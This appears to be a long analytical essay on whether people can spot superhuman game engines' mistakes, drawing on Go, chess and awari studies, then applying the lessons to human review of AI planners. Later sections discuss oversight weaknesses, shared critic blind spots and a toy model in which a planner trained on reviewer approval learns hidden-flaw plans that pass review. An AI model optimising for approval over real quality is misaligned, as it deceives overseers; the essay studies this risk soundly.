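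Stockfish's network evaluates positions and does not propose moves, so Stockfish never plays from it alone in a game. Adding search sharply cut both engines' errors, and Leela still made fewer in the four cases tested. That comparison gave each engine 400 positions per move, which also favours Leela. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* reports that Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions to match Leela's strength at 400.

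Sadmine and colleagues provide some evidence about which errors people would notice. They looked at winning positions where Black has one pawn left, because human players usually don't miss a chance to capture it. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish's network made 2,388 mistakes. The pawn was under attack in 87% of them, compared with 57.5% of the positions the network played correctly. Mistakes like these may well look absurd to an ordinary player.

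In most of the other endings the pattern is reversed. In all eight endings of this kind, the pawn was under attack less often when Leela erred than when it played correctly, and its mistakes were concentrated in positions without an obvious capture. The researchers did not check whether taking the pawn was the right move in each case, and their remark about what humans usually see is their own judgement.

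### Go endgames and awari

Go has no tablebases because the board fills up instead of emptying, but some late positions split into small, independent areas. A program can calculate the value of each area and combine the results exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 problems from a 1994 book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White is to play and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even the smallest waste loses the game.

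A strong KataGo network on its own chose a winning move in 58% of the problems, and in 74% with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions, taken from perfect games that start from some of the same problems, it scored 94% and 98%. As the researchers doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, only K1 wins, but KataGo switched between three losing moves during a search of more than 200,000 visits and never chose it. It put White's chance of winning at 30% to 34%, although White has a forced win.

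KataGo lost 11 of 120 games when it played White against the solver from winning positions. The solver won all 120 with White. Husna and Müller found that KataGo goes wrong in simple-looking endgames with long corridors of similar value, where it tends to prefer a capture worth slightly less than the best move. An ordinary player would hardly notice such an error. Berlekamp and Wolfe could find the right moves by hand because they had a mathematical theory of these endgames and time to apply it.

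The puzzles are artificial, and half a point decides each one. If KataGo were winning a game by 20 points, errors of this size would be slack moves and it would still win. They matter when two engines of similar strength reach a close endgame.

The clearest case of experts overlooking an engine's errors comes from awari, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds. Husna and Müller recall that people assumed two of the best programs were almost perfect until the computer scientists John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game completely. The solution showed that the programs had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. If "correct" means the move with the best possible score, some of the other moves were slack but did not change the winner. Even so, nobody had suspected that so many moves were wrong.

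### What a lost pair of games proves

No exact solution exists for a whole game of Go, but match results can still prove that errors occurred. With a fractional komi a game cannot end in a draw, so the same colour always wins under perfect play from the empty board, though nobody knows which. If an engine loses to another engine once as Black and once as White, it had the winning colour in one of those games and made an error in that game that changed the outcome.

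Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, apply the same reasoning to self-play. If a program sometimes wins as Black and sometimes as White against itself, it makes mistakes. The share of games with a mistake is at least the share won by the less successful colour. When the SAI networks played identical copies of themselves, Black won 30% of the games, so at least 30% of those games contained a mistake.

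DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. If each version took Black 50 times, as is usual in engine matches, the older version had the colour that wins under perfect play in 50 games and lost them all. It therefore made an outcome-changing error in at least 50 games. With a 60–40 split, the minimum would be 40.

This counts games, not errors. Every outcome-changing error in Go passes the win to the other side, so a player who starts with a won position and loses has made one more such error than the opponent. In the other 50 games, the older AlphaGo may have made no such errors.

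Some of these errors were probably visible. Silver's figure of one delusion in about every five games would account for roughly ten of the 50, if delusions were as common against AlphaGo Zero as before. Smaller errors that human opponents had been unable to exploit would most likely explain the other 40 or so. But AlphaGo Zero may have led its opponent into delusions more often than people did, so this division is only a guess.

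A match rarely ends 100–0. Elo ratings, which chess and Go players use to express strength, convert a difference of D points into an expected score:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

An Elo gap of 400 gives the stronger engine an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Suppose it wins 91 of 100 games of Go, with the colours swapped in each of 50 pairs. Its nine losses fall in at most nine pairs, so it won both games in at least 41 pairs. The weaker engine therefore made an outcome-changing error in at least 41 games. In general, if the stronger engine wins W of 100 games, the weaker one made such an error in at least W − 50.

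| Elo gap | Expected score of the stronger engine | Games out of 100 with a proven error by the weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 14 |
| 200 | 76% | 26 |
| 400 | 91% | 41 |
| 800 | 99% | 49 |

These are minimums. If neither colour is easier to play, a gap of 400 means that the weaker engine loses about 45 games in which it had the winning colour, and the stronger one loses about five such games.

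The argument applies to each generation of engines. DeepMind's chart rates the AlphaGo that beat Lee at about 3500 and AlphaGo Master, a later version, at about 4750. By the formula, a gap of 1,250 points means that the earlier version, which looked nearly unbeatable to people, would win only about one game in 1,300 against Master.

Ratings within one family of programs should be read with care, however, because they often come from chains of games between neighbouring versions. The strong KataGo network in the endgame study has a self-play rating of about 13,500, and a weak one that Husna and Müller also tested has about 7,100. Taken literally, the formula predicts that the weak network would win about one game in 10¹⁶. Yet on the original Berlekamp and Wolfe problems, with 100 visits, the strong network found a winning move 74% of the time and the weak one 44%. A huge rating gap can accompany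 a modest gap in accuracy on particular positions, because a small advantage can grow over the hundreds of moves in a long game.

Match results prove less in chess because most games between top engines are draws. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Leela 53.5–46.5, with 23 wins to 16. If all the openings were drawn with best play, each of those 39 decisive games contained an error. But organisers often choose unbalanced openings to avoid draws, so in some of those games one side may have been losing from the start. The 61 draws could also contain errors that cancelled out, such as when one engine blundered and the other missed the win.

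A match also cannot reveal an error that both engines share, such as misjudging rings. Even when a stronger engine wins, the score does not show which move lost the game.

### Engines that contradict themselves

The third standard needs neither a solution nor a better player. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, looks for contradictions between an engine's own evaluations. The researchers used four rules for chess:

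- If a position has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- If White and Black swap positions and the other side is to move, nothing should change.
- On a board without pawns or castling rights, turning or reflecting the board makes no difference.
- The evaluation should stay roughly the same after the engine's own recommended move, since that move is supposed to be the best.

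The tests of three of the rules used 400,000 middle-game positions from games between masters. The rule about turning the board needs positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so its test used 200,000 randomly generated positions. Leela scored each position using 400 visits, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than a given amount.

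| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A gap of 0.5 is as big as the difference between a draw and an even chance of a win or a draw. For the recommended move, 0.03% is about 120 positions in 400,000. In one of them, from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move it estimated the chance at 0%, because White could force checkmate. In this case the contradiction revealed a blunder as well as a bad evaluation.

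Swapping the colours produced few contradictions, probably because Leela encodes the board from the perspective of the player to move, so its network receives almost the same input for both versions. An engine can pass this check and still be wrong about both positions. If it wrongly evaluates a fortress as breakable, it will usually do the same on the mirrored board. The rates in the table are therefore minimums for badly wrong evaluations.

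More search reduced the contradictions, but slowly. Eight times as many visits cut the failures on recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. The researchers also wrote a program that altered pawnless positions step by step to make the contradiction larger. With Leela at 1,600 visits, it found gaps of more than 0.75 in about 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. Deliberate search makes rare failures easier to find, as it did in the attacks on KataGo.

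Stockfish contradicted itself too. With its neural evaluation, its score changed by more than 0.5 after its recommended move in 1.1% of positions. This does not show that Stockfish is less consistent than Leela, because Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning once it is confident enough, while Leela does so only for a proven mate. Comparing two versions of Stockfish at equal strength is more informative. The version with the old handwritten evaluation had to search about 50 times as many positions as the neural one, and it was more consistent. When the researchers cut its search to the same size, it contradicted itself about as often as the neural version or more often, and much more often when they turned or reflected the board. They took this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

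The researchers describe these failures as blunders that a chess novice can recognise. A novice can see that a position and its mirror image should have the same score, but would have to run the engine on both to notice the error. Someone watching a game sees the evaluation of only one of them and has nothing to compare it with.

### What would show whether people had noticed

None of these studies asked people to find the errors they counted. The positions they cover also differ from those in ordinary play. A tablebase lists every way of placing a few pieces, including many that no game would reach, and Leela made its 89 mistakes with few pieces left on the board. Match results cover whole games but do not identify the errors. So nobody can yet say how many errors people miss. Lan and colleagues came closest to testing this with human judges, but their amateurs could see the engine's better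 move while judging the bad one.

A direct test could use positions where the answer is certain. Researchers would collect outcome-changing errors that an engine made with a full search and mix them with correct moves from similar endings at the same decision depth. Players of several stated strengths would see each position and move, without an engine or the opponent's reply, and say whether the move throws away a win or a draw. Without the correct moves, a player who called every strange move a mistake would score perfectly.

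If players flag a share h of the errors and a share f of the correct moves, a simple correction for guessing estimates the share of errors they really recognise:

$$r = \frac{h - f}{1 - f}$$

Players who flag 40% of the errors and 25% of the correct moves would, after correcting for guessing, fail to recognise 80% of the errors. The same test could be used on middle-game positions by replacing the tablebase with a much stronger engine, although that engine would sometimes be wrong. Repeating the test after showing players the opponent's best reply would separate the errors they could have prevented from those they could recognise only after seeing the reply.

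## Can strong players tell an engine's mistake from a good move they do not understand?

A strong player judging an engine's moves can raise a *false alarm*, by calling a good move a mistake, or make a *miss*, by accepting a mistake as good. A player who trusts the engine more will usually raise fewer false alarms but miss more mistakes.

False alarms are a serious problem when real mistakes are rare. Let e be the share of the engine's moves that are mistakes, and let h and f again be the shares of mistakes and of good moves that the player flags. The chance that a flagged move really is a mistake is

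$$\frac{h e}{h e + f(1-e)}$$

Suppose an engine makes one mistake in 500 moves, and a professional flags 80% of the mistakes and 2% of the good moves. In 10,000 moves, the professional flags 16 of the 20 mistakes and about 200 good moves, so only 7% of the flags are correct. The professional misjudges about 204 moves in total, while a spectator who approved every move would misjudge only 20 but never catch a mistake. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a sensible expert might stop objecting to a superhuman engine's strange moves and then miss its real mistakes.

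### Good moves that looked like mistakes

AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol is the most famous good move that strong players mistook for an engine's error. It was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line from the edge. AlphaGo did it to a stone on the fourth line, and Go teachers had long warned that this gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

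*What was so great about move 37*, a forum post about the broadcast, describes how Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming the person entering the moves had misclicked. The commentators then said they did not understand the move, and later that it was a known bad one. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to answer it. Fan Hui, who had played against AlphaGo for five months as an adviser to DeepMind, also found the move odd, but said it took him about ten seconds to see how it worked with the other black stones.

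American Go E-Journal reports that the professionals also could not tell who was ahead, while Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident since the midway point.

Later analysis supports AlphaGo's move 37, though the win itself doesn't prove that the move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would make one other exchange first and then play the same move. Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that the move could challenge long-held beliefs about the game.

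After the match, professionals became more willing to accept strange moves. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, told DeepMind (2017) that "no move is impossible to play anymore". This is a reasonable lesson from move 37, but it also means that a move's strangeness is now only weak evidence of a mistake.

**AlphaGo against itself.** Zhou and Gu Li also helped Fan Hui analyse games that AlphaGo played against itself. Fan, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, describes one in which four of White's moves puzzled them:

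- Move 20 broke with convention so plainly that Fan assured readers it was not a misprint. After working through many variations, the three had reached no definite conclusion about it.
- Move 34 ignored a spot that professionals would normally feel obliged to take. Zhou insisted that he would have played there.
- Move 126 lost territory and gave up a useful threat against a black group. Fan called it a mistake.
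- Move 136 seemed to give away points. The analysts spent several hours finding its purpose, and then Zhou found a black reply that refuted their explanation. A simpler idea rescued the move, because White would still profit if Black captured the three stones they had been trying to save.

The analysts therefore accepted move 136 for a reason that turned out to be wrong. Their verdict survived only because they kept looking.

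Move 126 is the best candidate for a real mistake, but AlphaGo's estimates don't show whether it was one. AlphaGo put White's chance of winning at 44% after move 106 and 47% after move 133, a slight rise over the stretch that includes move 126. But Black may also have made mistakes in that stretch, since Zhou thought Black played poorly there. Move 126 was probably not the kind of slack move that an engine plays when it is winning easily, because AlphaGo rated White slightly behind.

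The professionals also misjudged how far ahead White was. After about 80 moves, Gu and Zhou called the game totally one-sided in White's favour, while AlphaGo put White's chance of winning at 51.5%. When Fan told them the figure, they recalled games in which a few soft moves had wiped out an apparently huge lead. The lead later changed hands, which fits AlphaGo's estimate, although White won.

Silver told Communications of the ACM that AlphaZero often gives up a lot of material for a long-term advantage, in ways that chess players can find shocking. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives a line that shows why such moves are hard to judge. White puts a bishop on g5, Black attacks it by playing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour looks pointless because the bishop could have gone to e3 at once. A few moves later, White gives up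 the queen for a knight and a bishop and has the better position, because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. The same sacrifice loses if that pawn is still on its original square.

A player can't tell these two sacrifices apart by material alone, or distinguish them from the rook that Berliner expected a three-ply program to throw away to delay the loss of a bishop. The player has to work out what each sacrifice achieves, and AlphaZero's reasons may lie well beyond the few moves most people can calculate.

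### Deep Blue's rook move and Kasparov's resignation

The most famous case of a strong player failing to recognize an engine's mistake comes from Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, he had two pawns close to promotion. Deep Blue, in a bad position, moved a rook to d1, where it did nothing to stop them. Its team resigned one move later.

*Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, says that the rook move puzzled him and that he attributed it to "superior intelligence". The obvious alternative was a check on f5. On the usual account, he concluded that Deep Blue had rejected the check because it led to a loss too many moves ahead for any person to see. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, repeats the statistician Nate Silver's summary that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good".

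Two members of the IBM team have blamed a bug. Murray Campbell told Silver that the program could not choose a move and picked one at random, according to a report carried by MacSurfer. Campbell said only that the bug "may have" led Kasparov to misunderstand what Deep Blue could do. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a chess forum thread, quotes the book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips. Hsu wrote that a known bug made the program play the rook to d1 instead of the check it had intended, and that the team fixed the bug that night. One poster doubted that anyone would program an engine to move at random. In both accounts, the move did not come from deep calculation.

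Journalists have added to the confusion. In 2012, Finley quoted the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Deep Blue was losing the first game, so Seirawan must have meant a move from the second.

The rook move was bad, but it probably didn't change the result. The grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 notes, reprinted by Friedel, give a long line in which White also wins after the check. Kasparov misjudged the machine, and he had to play it again the next day.

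In the second game, Deep Blue played White and could have won two pawns with its queen. Nunn remarks that most computers would have taken them, but that Black would then have had considerable counterplay. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and put its bishop on e4, which left Black with no active plan. Kasparov, who had earlier mistaken a bad move by Deep Blue for a deep one, took this good move as a sign of human help and accused IBM of cheating.

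Deep Blue then made a real mistake on move 44, putting its king on f1 when Nunn considered h1 winning. Kasparov did not see the difference and resigned a move later. His friends told him the next morning that he could have drawn by moving his queen to e3 and eventually giving *perpetual check*, an endless series of checks that White cannot escape.

The Independent's *Chess* column calls the final position drawn, and Nunn's main line also ends in equality. According to the column, a computer found a pawn move that seemed to win for White, but further analysis found a pawn move for Black that restored the draw. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* says only "possibly drawn", and this caution is justified because the position has far too many pieces for a tablebase. If the Independent and Nunn are right, Deep Blue threw away a win on move 44, and Kasparov then resigned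 a drawn game.

It is much less clear whether the bug contributed to that resignation. It could have, because a player who believes that his opponent sees everything has little reason to look for a flaw in its winning line. But the draw was hard to find, and Black looked lost if the queens came off, so a player could have missed the draw against any opponent. Boyd, an engineer at the University of Houston, accepts that the rook move affected Kasparov but says that nobody will ever fully understand how it affected his play.

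### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero does

In a more controlled study, Schut and colleagues extracted directions from AlphaZero's internal representations that seemed to correspond to chess ideas absent from human games, and collected positions where each idea was important. They then asked four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one just below 2700, to find the best continuation.

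In the study, each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
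| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, chance would rarely produce a total gain this large. But nobody attempted the second set without first seeing AlphaZero's lines, so the gain could also have come from easier puzzles or from practice. The researchers note that the puzzles varied in difficulty and quality.

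Even the best players in the world missed three quarters of these moves at first. The researchers had selected positions where AlphaZero's ideas differ from human ones, so this is not the players' usual rate of disagreement with it. After the training, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then played something else. One grandmaster considered the right move, a pawn advance, but rejected it because Black could answer with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. AlphaZero allowed that answer because it judged the rook to be badly placed afterwards.

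In an earlier puzzle on the same idea, this player had found AlphaZero's move but missed a later queen move. After seeing the full line, the player wrote "Seems convincing to me." The study doesn't show whether the grandmasters would have found a wrong line equally convincing. The researchers had filtered the puzzles for quality, and they treated AlphaZero's choice as the right answer throughout, so a player who correctly rejected an unsound AlphaZero move would have lost a point.

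Neither this study nor the one by Lan and colleagues measures how often strong players correctly judge whether a single engine move is sound.

### Do people still correct engines?

In *freestyle* chess, people and engines play as a team. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post on a computer science blog, says that such teams beat computers playing alone, "at least for awhile". In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the best-known freestyle tournament ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. They seem to have won by directing the computers well, for example by choosing which positions to search longer, rather than by overruling them with better chess judgement.

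This suggests that people could once contribute even when they could not out-calculate the engine. A person can notice that two engines disagree, or that an evaluation is drifting, and spend more time on that position. This doesn't mean the same people could have spotted a mistake by looking at the move.

Correspondence chess is the nearest thing to a continuing experiment. Players have days for each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. Games between the leading players now mostly end in draws, which are hard to interpret. If chess is a draw with best play, a player can correct an engine's evaluation many times without winning a game. Both players also have strong engines, so their results show how well each uses an engine compared with the other, but not what either adds to an engine playing alone.

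A better test would match a human and an engine against the same engine alone, with equal computing power and slightly unbalanced openings, so that a good correction could change the result. Go would suit this test because a fractional komi rules out draws. According to the 2016 post, nobody had yet seen a reason to hold top-level freestyle tournaments in Go. The ring attacks are now a reason. An amateur who takes over at the right moment can stop them, so a person and KataGo are stronger than KataGo alone, at least in those positions.

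### Three levels of help

How well people can judge an engine's move depends on what else they can see and do. Kasparov saw only Deep Blue's moves, while the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study also saw AlphaZero's main lines. Anyone with a copy of an engine can play on against it from any position.

| Help | What the person can check | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes that may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
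| Only the move | The position, by counting and calculating | Failed ladders, groups short of liberties, quick checkmates | Anything deeper than the person can calculate |
| Main line and score | Each reply in the line, and whether the score fits the position | Overlooked replies, fortresses scored as wins | Cases where neither the line nor the person includes the punishing move |
| Playing on | Whether the engine can achieve the result it predicts | Rings, and threats beyond the search | Small losses that the person cannot exploit |

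**Seeing only the move.** A person who relies on general principles will raise false alarms about moves like move 37, because the engine has often found an exception to the principle. Exact procedures are more reliable. Counting the liberties of a ring gives the same answer however strong the engine is. The 7% in the earlier example applies only if mistakes are equally rare in every type of position. In a type of position where the engine goes wrong half the time, the same professional's flags would be right about 98% of the time. Someone who knows an engine's blind spots should therefore trust their own count there and be much slower to object elsewhere.

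When players can see the engine's main line and score, the line helps mainly by reducing false alarms, because it shows what the move is for. The grandmaster who had put the bishop straight on e3 called the detour to g5 clever after seeing AlphaZero's calculations. If seeing the line and score cut the false-alarm rate of the professional in the example from 2% to 0.2%, about 44% of the moves he flagged as mistakes would be mistakes.

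The score also lets a person compare the engine's judgement with their own. A club player who sees a sealed-off board and an evaluation of seven pawns has good reason to suspect a fortress. The commentators on AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee could not make this comparison.

An engine's main line comes from the search that chose the move, so it usually repeats the search's mistake. If KataGo wrongly rates a ring as safe, its line will probably show both players moving elsewhere, and a person who checks only the moves in the line will find nothing wrong. Seeing the engine's score can also lead a person to drop a correct doubt. Gu and Zhou gave up their view of the self-play game as soon as they heard AlphaGo's figure, and they would presumably have believed a wrong figure just as readily.

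A person can test an engine's move by playing on and choosing replies that the engine's line leaves out. Pelrine beat KataGo this way. Sometimes one extra move is enough to reveal a mistake, as when Leela recommended a rook move in a master game and then rated it as lost.

By resigning, Kasparov also gave up his chance to test whether Deep Blue's king move had let him escape. If he had played on and moved his queen to e3, he might have found the draw, although he would still have had to think of the idea.

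If a person repeatedly beats an engine from a position it rates as won, the engine has misjudged the position or can't play it properly. If the person keeps losing, the engine's move may still have been a mistake, because a superhuman engine can win a lost position against almost anyone. Having a second engine play the person's side can reduce this problem, unless both engines share a blind spot. In the half-point endgames, it took an exact solver to beat KataGo from positions KataGo should have won. A strong amateur playing the solver's side would probably have lost and concluded that KataGo's moves were fine.

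## Do the mistakes of game engines predict the mistakes of AI planners?

A *planner* is an AI system that proposes courses of action for people to approve or reject, such as a business strategy, a factory design or a research programme. Game engines offer some hope that people could review these plans well even when the planner is far more capable than they are. KataGo beats every professional and does not try to deceive spectators, yet an amateur can see when it has overlooked a danger to a ring of its stones. If a planner that deceives nobody makes the same kind of mistake, its reviewers should catch many of its bad plans.

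That conclusion requires planners to go wrong for similar reasons, and reviewers to notice before the plan goes ahead. Few people have defended the whole argument in writing. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a discussion on the forum LessWrong during the match, comes close. One commenter argued that it hardly matters if a machine finds a harmful and stupid way to follow its instructions, as long as it can only recommend actions, because a person will step in.

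A startup founder in the same thread expected companies to use AI in this way because executives fear being blamed for a machine's mistake. But the founder also gave a good reason to doubt the reviewers. A restaurant can go back to a human cook if its burger-flipping robot fails, but a company whose strategy fails loses hundreds of millions and finds out only once the strategy has played out. By contrast, people watching an engine's game see the ring captured within the hour.

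### "Superhuman with bugs"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, flatly denied that people could spot a superhuman engine's mistakes, then partly retracted this claim within days. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) compared a professional who thinks AlphaGo has erred to someone who thinks they can see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. He argued that if you think the best move is X and the engine plays Y, you should conclude that you misjudged X or Y.

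He wrote this before game four. Afterwards he added that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow but a few were actually stupid. He gave the name "Kasparov Window" to the range in which a machine partly outplays people but still has flaws they can learn to exploit, and said the window might be wider than he had thought. He maintained that chess engines had left it years earlier.

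The evidence since then supports his rule as a default, with exceptions. Stronger Go engines arrived, as he expected, but an amateur can still see KataGo's mistakes with rings. In chess he is right about nearly every move, but Stockfish scores some blocked positions as winning when a person can see they are drawn. A reviewer therefore has to know when to trust their own judgement. Go players know to distrust KataGo about rings, but nobody has a comparable list of weaknesses for planners.

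Yudkowsky also thinks that plans in the real world are harder to judge than moves in Go, whose few rules people understand completely. He imagines someone in the 11th century looking at a diagram of an air conditioner. Not knowing how pressure affects heat, they would dismiss it as nonsense, even though it shows the best way to cool their house.

This example is about false alarms. A reviewer who rejects every plan they don't understand is fairly safe from bad plans, but also rejects the good ones that make a superhuman planner worth having.

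### Is checking easier than generating?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users intend (*alignment*), has made the best-known case for human review. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to Yudkowsky's claim that people could not verify important proposals from an AI, such as contributions to alignment research. Christiano calls the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that practical experience in almost every field of research and development shows that checking a solution is much easier than producing one.

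He does not mention game engines in his argument, which depends on someone finding a planner's errors but not on those errors being simple. In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished finding a flaw from confirming one. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, a person can judge much more easily whether it is real.

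Game engines' mistakes are often hard to find but easy to recognize once shown. Nobody noticed KataGo's weakness with rings for years, but a player who sees one captured understands the mistake at once. Leela's losing rook move in a master game became obvious as soon as the engine looked one move further. There are exceptions. Professionals took until the next day to agree that Lee's wedge in game four didn't work, and an exact solver had to expose KataGo's half-point endgame errors.

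Confirming that a plan has no flaw is harder than finding a flaw. One strong reply can be enough to expose a bad move, but to be sure that a move is good, a player has to consider every reply. A reviewer who has rejected three plans, each for a different flaw, still doesn't know whether the fourth is sound or has a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to remove these faults because buyers don't notice them. He expects alignment research that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way, with important faults that the people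 in charge don't know to look for.

A commenter on the essay objected that a buyer only needs an object to make life better, and that research into popular products mostly turns up clever features. The flaws in Wentworth's refrigerator are like slack moves in a game, because it still keeps food cold. Wentworth's argument is persuasive for plans that a small unnoticed fault would ruin. But he can't infer how common those plans are from household goods, because buyers would return a refrigerator that didn't cool.

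Another comment describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly and that is impractical to test repeatedly. It fails, and even in hindsight a worker can't tell whether their own part was at fault. If each part has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. A reviewer who examines one part will usually be correct to find nothing wrong with it. KataGo faces a similar problem in the position with the columns, where one missed reply loses, but researchers can replay that game and find the move, while the workers get only one attempt.

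### Many planners and many critics

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in *The Open Agency Model* a way to organise review that doesn't rely on one person noticing a mistake. Several AI models would produce different plans for the same goal, and independent critics would compare them. People would choose a plan with the critics' help, and separate systems would carry it out in small steps with fixed budgets. Other systems would monitor the results so that people could revise the plan. Poorly explained plans would be good candidates for rejection.

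His model is for building a factory or developing a drug, and he doesn't rest his case on games. He says a single system is fine for playing a board game or driving a car, where decisions come quickly.

Some plans are too large for any person to check. A commenter gave the example of surgery by tiny machines, which might involve terabytes of instructions, and said people would need other AI systems to check them. The commenter suggested asking 10 to 20 other models and comparing their answers, so that deceptive or mistaken ones stand out.

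This works only to the extent that the critics fail independently. If each critic misses 30% of bad plans and their misses are independent, all five critics miss a given bad plan only about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). But if 5% of bad plans fall into a blind spot that all the critics share, at least 5% get through, however many critics there are.

Go shows that a shared blind spot is a realistic worry. Different teams built Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo, yet all three misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones. A panel of these engines would have unanimously approved a move that abandoned such a group. Today's language models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so they may share blind spots too. Drexler asks for diverse critics, but choosing critics from different makers is clearly not enough to avoid shared blind spots.

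His small steps may help more, because they turn one long plan into a series of positions that people can reassess. They would have helped against the ring attack, where KataGo had more than 100 moves in which to save its stones. They help less when an early step can't be undone.

### What planners share with engines

Planners built on language models share some of the features that cause engines' mistakes. They rely on learned judgement, which can be wrong about a whole type of situation. Many also explore alternatives before they answer, but usually by writing out reasoning or comparing several drafts rather than with a systematic tree search like KataGo's. If the judgement that guides the exploration is wrong, more exploration may not correct it.

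Errors also cluster in situations that were rare in training, as KataGo's did with rings. Almost every merger or new drug programme is unusual in some respect, so an AI planner should meet rare cases far more often than KataGo meets a ring. This is a reason to expect more errors from planners, though not necessarily errors that people can see.

A planner's confidence may be no better a guide to its mistakes than an engine's. If planners stay as confident as KataGo does while it is losing a ring of stones, a reviewer who spends extra time only on plans the planner marks as doubtful will approve the worst ones.

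### What games have that plans lack

An amateur Go player can tell whether a ring of stones is in danger by counting its liberties, because the amateur knows all the rules and can see the whole board. But a plan for a factory depends on facts that the document may not contain, such as whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt, so a reviewer can understand the plan perfectly and still miss the problem.

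Exact scores and quick results make engines strong, and they also help spectators learn to judge play. A Go player learns from thousands of finished games what a dying group looks like. Few people have reviewed even a hundred large plans and seen how they turned out. Reviewers also can't learn which of their objections were false alarms, because the plans they rejected never went ahead.

KataGo could practise on millions of games, but no planner can build millions of factories. A planner will therefore have less experience with large plans than KataGo has with Go, and some of its errors may be cruder. Christiano expects early planners to get around this by practising smaller tasks with quick results and then combining those skills in large projects. Such a planner might be excellent at every part of a project but weak at fitting the parts together, because it had little feedback on that.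 Reviewers also tend to specialise in parts, so they may miss these errors.

Recognising even the visible errors of a Go engine takes an amateur player's skill. Recognising similar errors in a plan takes an amateur's grasp of every field the plan involves, but a reviewer who understands the finances of a drug programme may be a complete beginner in its chemistry.

AI planners get less practice than game engines, which should make their mistakes more frequent and perhaps easier to see. But hidden facts, slow results and narrow expertise make reviewers worse at catching them. Games can't show which effect is larger, because their conditions are easy for both engines and spectators.

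### When the planner trains on approval

Developers don't use spectators' opinions to train game engines, but they commonly train language models partly on human ratings, and they might train a planner to produce plans that reviewers approve. The planner would then learn to obtain the same approval that serves as the safety check.

Suppose a planner is trained on reviewers' approval. At first, 90% of its plans are good, 5% have a flaw that reviewers usually notice, and 5% have a flaw that they never notice. Reviewers approve 90% of the good plans, 20% of the visibly flawed ones, and all of the ones with a hidden flaw. Each round of training multiplies each kind of plan's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

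| Rounds of training | Good plans | Bad plans | Plans that reviewers approve | Bad plans that reviewers reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 87% | 40% |
| 2 | 93% | 7% | 90% | 3% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% | 91% | 0% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 93% | 0% |

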